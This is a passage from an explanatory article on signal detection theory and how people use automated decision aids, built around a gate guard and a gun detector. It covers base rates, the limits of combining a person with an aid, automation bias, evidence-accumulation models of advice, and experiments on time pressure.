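The theory treats every look at an object as a noisy measurement, as if the guard scored the object on how much it looks like a gun. Guns score higher than phones on average, but a badly lit phone may score higher than a half-hidden gun. In the simplest version, the scores for guns and harmless objects form two overlapping bell-shaped curves of equal width.

Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which the guard says "gun". A lower criterion catches more guns and causes more false alarms, but leaves d′ unchanged. Researchers calculate d′ from two observed rates:

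d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If half of all objects are guns and the criterion lies midway between the curves, a guard with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 3 is right 93%.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains why the percentage of correct answers can mislead. Suppose two people take a test of memory for faces. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. They can tell old faces from new about equally well (both have a d′ of about 2), but the first scores 84% overall and the second 74%, because the second is more willing to say "yes". Similarly, a guard who calls the police more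 often than a colleague may be equally good at telling threats from harmless events.

### How many alerts are right?

Suppose the gate detector flags 95% of visible guns and 5% of harmless objects, which gives it a d′ of about 3.3, and that 1 visitor in 100 carries a gun the camera could see. Of 10,000 visitors, 100 are armed. The detector flags 95 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 unarmed visitors, so 95 of its 590 alerts, or about 16%, are correct.

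Someone who hears that the detector is "95% accurate" may well expect 95% of its alerts to be right. Kahneman and Tversky found the same neglect of base rates in their engineer-and-lawyer experiment. A base rate of 1 in 100 is also far too high for most real gates. At 1 in 100,000, only about one alert in 5,300 would be genuine.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any alert, the odds of a gun are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies them by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 95/5, or 19. The odds become 19 to 99, which is again a probability of 16%. Silence or a "clear" reading multiplies the original odds by the share of guns the detector misses divided by the share of harmless objects it correctly passes, which is 5/95. The odds then fall to 1 to 1,881.

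### What an ideal guard does with an alert

An alert that is right 16% of the time is still useful because it changes how much evidence the guard needs from the picture. That evidence can also be expressed as a ratio, which is 10 if the visible shape is ten times as likely to appear when the object is a gun as when it is harmless. Multiplying the current odds of a gun by this ratio gives the odds after the guard looks at the picture.

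*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the criterion that produces the best results on average. It depends on the odds against a target and on how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss.

| Detector's output | Odds of a gun | Evidence needed if both errors are equally bad | Evidence needed if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless call |
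|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 to 99 | 99 | 5 |
| Alert | 19 to 99 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| "Clear" | 1 to 1,881 | 1,881 | 94 |

If a miss and an unnecessary call are equally bad, the guard should call the police after an alert only if the picture favours a gun by more than about five to one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary call, the guard should call unless the picture favours a harmless object by nearly four to one, so an ideal guard may call about an object that is probably a phone.

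In both cost columns, the guard needs 361 times as much evidence after "clear" as after an alert. Meyer and Kuchar note that the size of this shift depends only on how good the aid is, not on the guard's eyesight or the costs of errors.

### The best that a guard and an aid can do together

Suppose the aid gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, and its errors are independent of the guard's. An ideal operator then adds the two scores together, giving more weight to the more sensitive source. The sensitivity of the pair is:

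d′ of the team = √(d′h² + d′a²)

where d′h is the guard's sensitivity and d′a is the aid's. The formula follows from weighting each score by its d′. The averages of the combined score for guns and for harmless objects are then d′h² + d′a² apart, while its standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives the result. A guard with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could together reach 3.6. With equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, the guard alone would be right 84% of the time, the aid alone 93%, and the ideal pair 96%.

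A yes-or-no output lowers this limit because it hides how strong the aid's evidence is. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can together reach about 1.3 with yes-or-no alerts, compared with 1.41 with graded scores. They approximate the new limit by subtracting 0.3 × d′h × d′a inside the square root. The gain is small when either the person or the aid is much better than the other. A person with a d′ of 1 and a yes-or-no aid with a d′ of 2 can together reach only about 2.06.

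Shared errors lower the limit further. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, showed that a group's best performance depends on the number of members, their sensitivities and how strongly their observations are correlated. For two equally sensitive partners whose scores have a correlation of r, the limit is d′ × √(2/(1 + r)). Two partners with a d′ of 1 would reach 1.41 with no correlation, 1.15 with a correlation of 0.5, and only 1 with a correlation of 1. A guard who looks at the same 16 pixels as the detector will share many of its errors. A second camera, or the knowledge that a theatre company is rehearsing on the site, provides more independent evidence.

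People can also forget that their own evidence overlaps with the AI's, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect. A guard who thinks "I saw a barrel, and the detector saw one too" may be counting the same dark smudge twice. In the paper's model, an ideal user always improves on the AI alone, but a user who neglects the overlap does worse than the AI alone once the AI is good enough.

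Using an aid can make an operator's errors overlap more with the aid's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that people's overall accuracy may stay the same with an aid while they get more answers right where the aid is right and fewer where it is wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would show no change, but these people would be less able to catch the aid's mistakes.

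### How real teams compare with the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments with a total of 113 people at an Australian university. Participants saw images made of orange and blue dots and had to name the more common colour, whose share averaged 52%, with no deadline. For some images, a simulated aid displayed its answer first. The experimenters set the aid to be right 93% of the time (d′ = 3) and told participants its accuracy.

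Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person and an aid might work together. In the "best decides" model, the more sensitive of the two makes every decision. In the "coin flip" model, the person keeps an answer when the aid agrees and settles disagreements at random. In the "probability matching" model, a person who disagrees with a 93% reliable aid accepts the aid's answer 93% of the time.

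The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by 0.54 on average. They remained 1.00 below the ideal for graded scores, 0.69 below the ideal for yes-or-no answers, and 0.29 below "best decides". They were right about 90% of the time, but could have reached 93% by copying the aid. Their sensitivity was closest to that of the probability-matching model, but the pattern of their answers did not fit that model.

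The participants moved their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. On average it was −0.54 after the aid reported a target and +0.60 after it reported none, where 0 is neutral and the best settings were about −1.19 and +1.19. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, but participants who saw this did no better than those who saw only its answer. Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference.

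People may do even worse with more realistic images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of bags, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their results came closest to the coin-flip model. This held whether the aid's answer came before or after the image, and whether knives were common or rare.

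With more reliable aids, people fall further short of the best possible performance. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 60% aid did not improve performance, but people came close to the ideal with it, because the best strategy is to almost ignore such an aid. People did better with the two more reliable aids but fell much further short of what was possible. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 127 people tested in 2023. They fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest.

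Face-matching experiments give a similar result. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments from 2023 in which people used a simulated facial-recognition system to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The people consistently did worse than the system alone. The pattern extends beyond simulated aids. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, although the combination beat both in about 30% of cases.

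In the dot experiments, people erred mainly by relying too little on the aid. Meyer and Kuchar find in earlier research that people tend to give too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. In some of those earlier experiments, people kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the true state of the system.

These studies don't show that a guard at a real gate would trust the detector too little. Participants in the dot experiments learned after every image whether they had been right, and each colour was dominant in about half the images. Following the aid on every image was therefore a good strategy. If the guard at the gate called the police after every alert, five out of six calls would be needless.

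### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

A single figure for reliance does not separate what operators do after an alarm from what they do when there is none. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting the absence of one "reliance". This sense of "reliance" is narrower than following an aid in general.

An aid's alerts and its "clears" can deserve very different amounts of trust. At the gate, 16% of alerts are right, compared with 99.95% of "clears". A guard who doubts every alert but never rechecks a quiet feed is consistent, because both habits match these rates.

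Changing the detector's threshold makes one output more trustworthy and the other less so. If the site lowers the threshold until the detector catches 99% of guns, the false-alarm rate rises to about 17% at the same d′. The detector then misses a gun in about one of every 8,200 "clear" results instead of one in 1,900, but fewer than 6% of alerts are right. The guard should now trust a "clear" more and an alert less, although the detector is no better or worse at telling guns from phones.

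How people respond to false alarms is less clear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, published in 2026, describes earlier driving-simulator studies with conflicting results. In some, drivers complied less with a system that gave more false alarms. In others, they complied about equally whatever the false-alarm rate. One study found a benefit from unreliability, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. In the paper's own experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

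An operator who ignores alarms after many false ones may be responding sensibly to the base rate, even if it looks careless. It becomes a mistake when the operator discounts alarms more than the odds justify, for example by dismissing an alert without looking at the picture.

### When is a check worth the time?

A guard with ten seconds lacks the ideal operator's time to weigh all the evidence, and may have to choose between following the aid and checking it badly. A simple calculation with invented figures shows when a check is worth making, and the same reasoning applies to any other figures.

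Suppose half of the objects in an exercise are guns, so that the detector's alerts and "clears" are each right 95% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, the detector makes 50 errors. An operator who checks carefully catches 60% of these errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs. This corrects 30 decisions and introduces 19 new errors, raising accuracy from 95% to 96.1%. An operator who hurries the check catches only 30% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct outputs. This corrects 15 decisions and introduces 47.5 new errors, lowering accuracy to 91.75%.

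The hurried check looks better than it is, because the guard catches six times as large a share of the errors as of the correct outputs. But there are 19 times as many correct outputs to spoil. In general, a check improves accuracy only if:

(share of errors caught) ÷ (share of correct outputs overturned) > (aid's accuracy) ÷ (aid's error rate)

For the 95% aid, the right-hand side is 19, so the careful check, with a ratio of 30, helps, while the hurried check, with a ratio of 6, does harm. If the aid were right only 80% of the time, the right-hand side would be 4 and both checks would help. If it were right 99% of the time, the right-hand side would be 99 and both would do harm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates team accuracy in much the same way, from how often people accept correct and incorrect advice.

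Following the aid without a check can therefore be reasonable under a deadline, even when the operator knows it makes mistakes. Genuine checks can also make decisions less accurate. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people remained less accurate than their simulated aid partly because they overruled it when it was right. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, and the person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

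A guard who can't check every output well might still check some. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs have low confidence scores and contain 40 of the 50 errors. If the guard hurriedly checked only those 200, correcting 12 errors and introducing 8, accuracy would rise to 95.4%. This works only if the errors are concentrated among the low-scoring outputs, which may stop being true when conditions change.

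#### Unequal costs

At the real gate, alerts and "clears" have to be calculated separately. Of the 590 alerts, 495 are false, so checking them can catch many errors while putting only 95 correct alerts at risk of being dismissed. But dismissing a correct alert means missing a gun. The table shows the harm from each policy, measured in needless police calls, with a missed gun treated as equal to either 20 or 50 such calls. The figures assume that the checks work as well on these alerts as they did in the exercise.

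| Policy | Needless calls | Flagged guns dismissed | Cost if a miss equals 20 calls | Cost if a miss equals 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call after every alert | 495 | 0 | 495 | 495 |
| Hurried check | 347 | 4.8 | 442 | 584 |
| Careful check | 198 | 1.9 | 236 | 293 |

The careful check is best whether a miss is as bad as 20 needless calls or 50. The hurried check is better than no check only if a miss is as bad as fewer than about 31 needless calls. A site that cares a great deal about missed guns may therefore have good reason to forbid quick dismissals, even though five in six alerts are false.

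By contrast, only 5 of the 9,410 "clears" hide a gun, so carefully checking them all would catch 3 guns and cause 188 needless calls. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 63 times as bad as a needless call. At a minute per check, it would take the guard about 157 hours, compared with about ten for the alerts.

#### The cost of delay

The careful check may also delay the police when the gun is real. In the exercise, the check produced 11 more correct decisions per 1,000 than following the aid. That gain would disappear if the delay made slightly more than 1 in 100 correct decisions too late.

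At the gate, if a miss does as much harm as 20 needless calls, the careful check reduces harm by the equivalent of 259 needless calls compared with calling after every alert. But it also delays about 93 genuine calls, so it is worthwhile only if each delay does less harm than about 2.8 needless calls, or a seventh of the harm of a miss. If a miss does as much harm as 50 needless calls, the limit falls to about one twenty-third of the harm of a miss. Whether a minute's wait does that much harm depends on how quickly the police could arrive and what the visitor could do in the meantime.

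If the guard can act in stages, calling and checking are less of an either-or choice. Locking an inner door is quick and easy to undo, so a false alarm does little harm, and the guard can lock it on weak evidence while looking at the picture again. Sending armed officers needs stronger evidence because a mistake could injure someone.

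## How does an aid's advice change a quick judgement?

Two guards could lock the inner door within seconds of the same alert, one because the object looks like a gun and the other because the screen shows the word "gun". An observer could not tell their reasons apart until an alert was wrong. Psychologists have proposed several ways an aid's advice can change a quick judgement. It may replace the operator's own search, steer the operator's eyes, act as the starting point for an estimate, or alter how fast the evidence for each answer builds up. More than one of these can happen in the same decision, but they lead to different predictions about how a deadline will affect the judgement.

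### Advice in place of a search

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who ran flight-simulation experiments in the 1990s, explained automation bias as a heuristic. Operators who have learned that the aid is usually right can save effort by following it without checking the instruments. A pilot might then miss a fault that the aid did not announce, even though a gauge shows it (an omission error), or shut down an engine because the aid gives a fire warning that the other instruments contradict (a commission error).

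The report *Automation* compares people who worked with an imperfect aid and people who worked without one. The aided group responded correctly to 88.67% of events and the unaided group to 83.68%. The aid was right 88% of the time, so the people using it were about as accurate as the aid. But the aid also made new kinds of error possible. On six events that tested for these errors, people without the aid were right 97% of the time. An aid can therefore raise average accuracy while putting at risk the judgements that nearly everyone gets right without it.

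How often people make errors when an aid gives wrong advice depends heavily on the task. In the later experiments described below, the error rate on such trials ranged from about 20% to almost 90%. Automation bias does not explain all of these errors, since people also make mistakes without an aid.

If people rely on the aid instead of searching, a deadline should increase both commission and omission errors, because searching takes time and relying on the aid takes almost none. People should also answer about as quickly when the advice is wrong as when it is right, because they have not looked at the object and so have no reason to hesitate.

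### Cues that steer the eye

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains the same errors in terms of attention. Busy operators give less attention to whatever the aid seems to be handling. They may not look at the original information, or may look but take in too little.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people attend to information according to how useful they expect it to be and how much effort it takes to get. At the gate, only about one "clear" in 1,900 misses a gun, so checking a feed the aid has cleared will rarely find one. A deadline makes checking even less worthwhile because it takes time away from the other feeds. These models therefore predict that hurried operators will check the feeds the aid flags and neglect the rest.

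Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested cues that point directly to a target. Their 56 students wore an augmented-reality headset, which displays images on top of the wearer's view of the room. On each trial, they studied a picture of a toy-block object for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 similar objects arranged around them. Sometimes they had no help. At other times the headset displayed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with the object marked, or an icon (the picture of the object, kept in view).

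The experimenters scripted the cues, which were always right for half of the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half. On those trials, the target was missing from the room and the cue indicated a lookalike. The correct response was to select a separate block that meant "not present".

A simple formula shows why an arrow saves so much time. Someone who checks objects one by one will find the target, on average, after checking half of them:

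search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time to inspect one and reject it, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. Warden and colleagues estimated T at about 0.4 seconds, so checking 24 objects takes nearly ten seconds. The arrow reduced those 24 inspections to one and saved about ten seconds compared with no cue, but users still had to confirm that the object was the right one.

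Students chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. The map had almost the same effect. With the icon, accuracy fell much less, from 80% to 43%, although searches took longer than with no cue. Each student in the group with imperfect cues saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the arrow and the icon is very large.

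Attention may explain only part of that gap. The arrow may also have done harm by making the check harder, because students with the arrow had to remember what they had seen several seconds earlier, while those with the icon could compare the object directly with the picture. Students also took longer to respond when a cue was wrong, even with the arrow. They must sometimes have noticed a problem, so the cue had not fully replaced their own inspection.

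Yeh and Wickens (2001), as described by Warden and colleagues, provide better evidence for the attention account. They gave soldiers a cue that was right 85% of the time, either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong. Headset cues also made people less likely to notice more important threats that had no cue, so a correct cue can lead to an omission error elsewhere in the scene.

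Warden and colleagues set no deadline. Under a deadline, an operator might be able to find the object in time only by following an arrow. The danger is that the operator also skips confirming the object to save more time. If the arrow saves a guard ten seconds of searching, the guard can use two of them to compare the object with the alert.

### Advice as an anchor

Some judgements are numbers, such as the chance that an object is a gun or a pathologist's estimate of the share of tumour cells on a slide. Researchers can then measure how far the advice moves the person:

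weight of advice = (F − I)/(A − I)

The weight of advice is (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose a guard first puts the chance of a gun at 20%, the aid displays 80%, and the guard settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.5, so the guard moved halfway towards the advice. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

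The weight can mislead when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the initial estimate is 78% and the advice is 80%, a final answer of 83% gives a weight of 2.5, though the guard changed the estimate by only five points. When the estimate and the advice are identical, the weight is undefined. A group can also average 0.5 without anyone moving halfway, if half ignore the aid and half copy it. A high weight is not necessarily a mistake. If the guard and the aid are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5, and it is higher if the aid is more accurate.

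In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchor was the number on the wheel. When an operator uses an aid, the likely anchor is the operator's own estimate if they form a view before seeing the aid's output (judgement-first), or the aid's output if they see it before forming a view (advice-first).

A deadline that cuts the adjustment short should therefore have opposite effects in the two orders. The invented figures below assume that the guards would say 20% without help and that the aid displays 80%.

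| Order of work | Final estimate with plenty of time | Final estimate with a deadline | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | 50% | 30% | Falls from 0.50 to 0.17 |
| Advice first | 65% | 75% | Rises from 0.75 to 0.92 |

In the advice-first row, the guard never gives an initial estimate, so the calculation uses the 20% from guards who saw no advice. Experiments that show the advice first also have to rely on a comparison group, so they can measure the average effect of the advice on a group but not its effect on one person.

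### How evidence builds up to a decision

The guard at the gate usually has to choose between answers such as "gun" and "phone", with no number to adjust. Evidence-accumulation models suit this kind of choice. They use both the answers people give and the time they take, so they can sometimes separate explanations that predict the same number of errors. The version in most of the studies below works like a race:

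1. Each possible answer has its own running total of evidence. The total begins at a start point, which varies at random from one decision to the next. An expectation can give one answer a head start.
2. While the operator looks at the object, each total rises at its own rate. A clear picture makes the total for the correct answer rise faster, and so does closer attention.
3. The first total to reach its threshold decides the answer. A high threshold means that the operator is being cautious.
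4. The response time is the time that the winning total took, plus a little for seeing the picture and pressing the key.

Suppose the object is a gun. The total for "gun" starts at 0 and rises by 40 points a second, while the total for "phone" starts at 20 by chance and rises by 30 points a second. With a threshold of 100, "gun" reaches it in 2.5 seconds and "phone" would need 2.7, so the guard answers correctly. With a threshold of 60, "phone" reaches it in 1.3 seconds and "gun" would need 1.5, so the guard answers wrongly. The lower threshold makes the answer about a second faster, but it leaves too little time for the total for "gun" to overtake the total for "phone".

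People seem to lower their thresholds when they hurry. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of tasks such as simulated air-traffic control and ship surveillance. Every reviewed study that raised time pressure found lower thresholds, whether the pressure came from a deadline, a faster flow of cases or an instruction to be quick. In one ship-classification study, people under tighter deadlines also took in evidence faster, but the gap between the rates for the right and wrong answers shrank, so the extra effort only partly made up for the lost time.

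### Does advice push one answer or hold back the other?

Advice could affect this race in two ways. It could make the total for the recommended answer grow faster, which modellers call excitation, or make the total for the opposite answer grow more slowly, which they call inhibition. Both would make people follow the aid more often, but advice could produce a decision on its own only through excitation.

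*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 24 people, mostly students, each made 2,400 decisions about pairs of simulated aircraft. For each decision, they had eight seconds to say whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come too close to each other. For half of the decisions, a simulated aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside the aircraft. The experimenters set the aid to be right 90% of the time, about as often as they expected people to be right without it.

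Participants were 94% accurate with correct advice and 73% accurate with incorrect advice, compared with 89% in both cases on matched trials without an aid. Nine in ten pieces of advice were correct, so overall accuracy with the aid was about 92%. This is slightly better than the people alone (89%) or the aid alone (90%). In the dot experiments, by contrast, people would have done better by copying the aid. The participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from incorrect advice.

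The response times help show how the advice worked. The table uses the invented rates from the gun example, but with both totals starting at 0 and a threshold of 100. In this hypothetical case, advice changes a rate by 10 points a second.

| Advice | Rate for the correct answer | Rate for the wrong answer | Time for the correct answer to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 2.5 seconds |
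| Correct, speeds up the advised answer | 50 | 30 | 2.0 seconds |
| Wrong, speeds up the advised answer | 40 | 40 | 2.5 seconds |
| Correct, slows down the opposite answer | 40 | 20 | 2.5 seconds |
| Wrong, slows down the opposite answer | 30 | 30 | 3.3 seconds |

Compared with having no aid, people were slower to answer correctly when the advice was wrong and no faster when it was right. Their correct answers took an average of 2.08 seconds with correct advice and 2.03 seconds on matched trials without it. With wrong advice, correct answers took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 without an aid. Inhibition would produce this pattern, whereas if advice mainly sped up the answer it favoured, correct advice should have made correct answers faster.

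Strickland and colleagues then fitted the full model to all the answers and response times. They found strong inhibition and only weak excitation, and the aid hardly changed people's thresholds. Inhibition can only slow an answer down, so the other answer still needs evidence from the aircraft to reach its threshold and win. In this account, the advice made people slower to contradict the aid, but they still had to judge the aircraft themselves. The excitation was probably too weak to trigger an answer without a look at the aircraft.

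Participants had good reason to keep looking, because the scoring scheme penalised them nine times as heavily for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice. They did not know the exact figure, but the instructions warned them that the difference was large. An operator who is penalised more for ignoring an alert than for following a false one may use advice quite differently.

The eight-second limit also put little pressure on participants, who usually answered in about two seconds and missed the limit on fewer than 1 in 500 trials. The aid did not save them time either. In the first session, they were slower with the aid (2.61 seconds) than without it (2.22 seconds), and this difference mostly disappeared in the second. Strickland and colleagues expect a cue to save time in tasks where people must search for the object, as the arrow did for the students with headsets.

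### When the aid becomes a trigger

*Automated decision aids* (2023), a later study by the same group, compared simulated aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People again judged aircraft conflicts. The 75% aid affected their answers and response times less than the 95% aid did, and they mostly used it as an adviser. With the 95% aid, they counted the advice directly as evidence for an answer. People who did this more also tended to report more trust in the aid.

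How advice changes a quick judgement seems to depend on how reliable the aid is compared with the person using it. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable. Advice that counts as evidence moves a decision part of the way to the threshold before the operator has learned anything from the picture. If the advice is strong enough and the threshold low enough, the advice alone could lead the operator to call the police.

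The 2026 guide also reanalyses an experiment in which people judged aircraft conflicts with or without the extra task of watching for particular call signs. The results are less clear. The guide reports Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. With the extra task, the factor for inhibition was 547, which is very strong evidence. Without it, the factor was 1.001, which is no evidence either way, although a different test on the same data did support inhibition. Evidence for excitation was weak in both conditions, and weaker with the extra task. Less excitation during that task could be useful, because advice that hurries people towards an answer leaves them less time to notice a call sign.

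#### A head start for agreeing

Advice can also bias people towards an answer before they weigh the evidence. Boag and colleagues describe a medical-image experiment in which a cue was right 65% of the time, and people began with a bias towards the diagnosis it indicated. Such a bias would matter more under a deadline, when the threshold for answering is lower. A starting bias of 20 points is a fifth of the way to a threshold of 100 but a third of the way to a threshold of 60.

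van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked for this effect with X-rays. In two experiments, each with 46 people recruited online, participants saw an image together with advice that the bone was or was not fractured, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. A message urged them to hurry at unpredictable moments. The experimenters set the advice to be right about 65% of the time in one experiment and 60% in the other. They told participants that some of it came from an AI and the rest from other people.

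People agreed with 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice in the first experiment, and 84% and 22% in the second. They took slightly longer to respond to advice with the AI label, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The fitted models suggested that they wanted a little more evidence before responding to this advice, though the support for this was weaker in the second experiment. The starting bias towards agreeing was 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the label.

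The estimated head start may partly reflect something that happened during the decision. In the fitted model for the first experiment, it was large when the advice was wrong and small when it was right, but people could not have known whether the advice was right before they examined the X-ray. For this reason, Strickland and colleagues did not allow thresholds to depend on the correct answer. They did test whether the advice itself shifted people's thresholds, which in their model would look the same as a head start, and found no support for it. The different response keys may also have mattered, since "agree" and "disagree" make people judge the advice, while "conflict" and "non-conflict" make them judge the aircraft.

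#### What a deadline would do

None of these modelling studies compared how people use an aid under long and short deadlines, so their implications for time pressure are predictions. If advice works mainly by inhibition, wrong advice will be most harmful when it delays the correct answer past the deadline. In the table's example, the guard needs 3.3 seconds to reach the correct answer against wrong advice. With a three-second limit, the guard must either miss the deadline or lower the threshold and risk more errors. Boag and colleagues similarly warn that answers contradicting the aid may become unacceptably slow.

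A deadline could also change which process people use. Suppose a guard is 92% accurate with a minute to look and 80% accurate with three seconds, while the detector is 90% accurate in both cases. With a minute, the guard is slightly more accurate than the detector and might use it only as an adviser. With three seconds, the guard is clearly less accurate and may begin to treat the detector's alerts as evidence in themselves. Relying more on the detector under pressure would often be right, but it would also make the guard less likely to notice when a flagged object was a phone.

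## Do people rely more on an aid when they are hurried?

In some experiments, people followed an aid more when they had a deadline. In others the deadline made no difference, and in one case people followed the aid less. The participants were mostly students and paid online volunteers.

The most encouraging result comes from a 2009 study by the psychologists Rice and Keller, described in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). They gave people a highly reliable aid and put some of them under time pressure. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone, much like the participants in the dot experiments. Hurried people tended to follow the recommendations and did as well as the aid or better. The deadline apparently kept them from overruling advice that was nearly always right.

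A follow-up in the 2013 paper found that the deadline helped only when the target was hard to find. People who can easily see the target have little to gain from an aid, so a deadline can only reduce their accuracy. The effect of a deadline also depends on how reliable the aid is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and those in a hurry depended more on the aid than those with time to evaluate its recommendations. The deadline did not make them better at judging when to rely on the aid, so their greater dependence improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed performance when it was not.

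### Luggage searches with no gain

Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in two luggage-screening experiments from 2020. Some participants searched the X-ray images without help, and others had a simulated aid of high or low reliability. Everyone had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds for others.

In one experiment, the aid's advice came first, and the shorter time limit worsened people's performance with or without an aid. In the other, people inspected the image before seeing the advice and giving their final answer, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for those without an aid. The aided participants had presumably also seen less of the bag, so they probably compensated by using the advice more. That would be a form of greater reliance, but it only kept their performance from getting worse. Unlike Rice and Keller's study, neither experiment showed hurried people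 doing better than unhurried ones.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how 45 novices searched bags for a gun or knife. Participants saw each bag for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse. Half of them had ten seconds per bag and half had five. For half of the bags, a simulated aid first showed a green or red signal. The experimenters scripted it to be right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 bags.

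People were right 90.4% of the time with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. The aid made them slightly less accurate (86.3%, against 88.3% without it). When a bag contained no weapon, people uncovered less of it if they had the aid or if they had less time. But the aid did not reduce searching more in the hurried group than in the unhurried group, and no other measure showed the hurried group relying more on the aid.

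The deadline changed which mistakes people made. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0, because hurried people needed more evidence before reporting a weapon. Running out of time counted as "no threat", which may explain part of the larger rise in misses. At an airport, a miss would be more dangerous than a false alarm.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice's studies used much tighter deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own participants, they add, had little reason to depend on an aid that was no better than they were. This explains the ten-second group well, since its sensitivity was 2.81 on a measure similar to d′, compared with 2.59 for the aid alone. It works less well for the five-second group, whose sensitivity was only 1.96. People in that group could probably have done better by relying more on the aid. Their only feedback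 was a percentage score after each block of 60 bags, so they may not have known that the aid was now better than they were.

A later experiment by the same laboratory does show more reliance. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, and people searched the images less when they were hurried and had the aid.

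### Advice on sick aliens

Luggage-screening experiments with limits of a few seconds mostly test how fast people can search. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used a task that takes about a minute of reasoning. Participants played doctors and prescribed one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules, such as which combinations of symptoms call for antibiotics. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5, and the rest scored 0.

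A simulated aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave an intermediate symptom as the reason for each recommendation. One group saw the advice first, another gave its own answer first, a third had no aid, and a fourth got a random mixture of these three conditions.

The time pressure came from two clocks on the screen. One counted down the time left in the session, and the other timed a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange and then red as the time ran out. People who answered before seeing the advice got 20 more seconds to reconsider afterwards. Participants could take longer than the recommended time.

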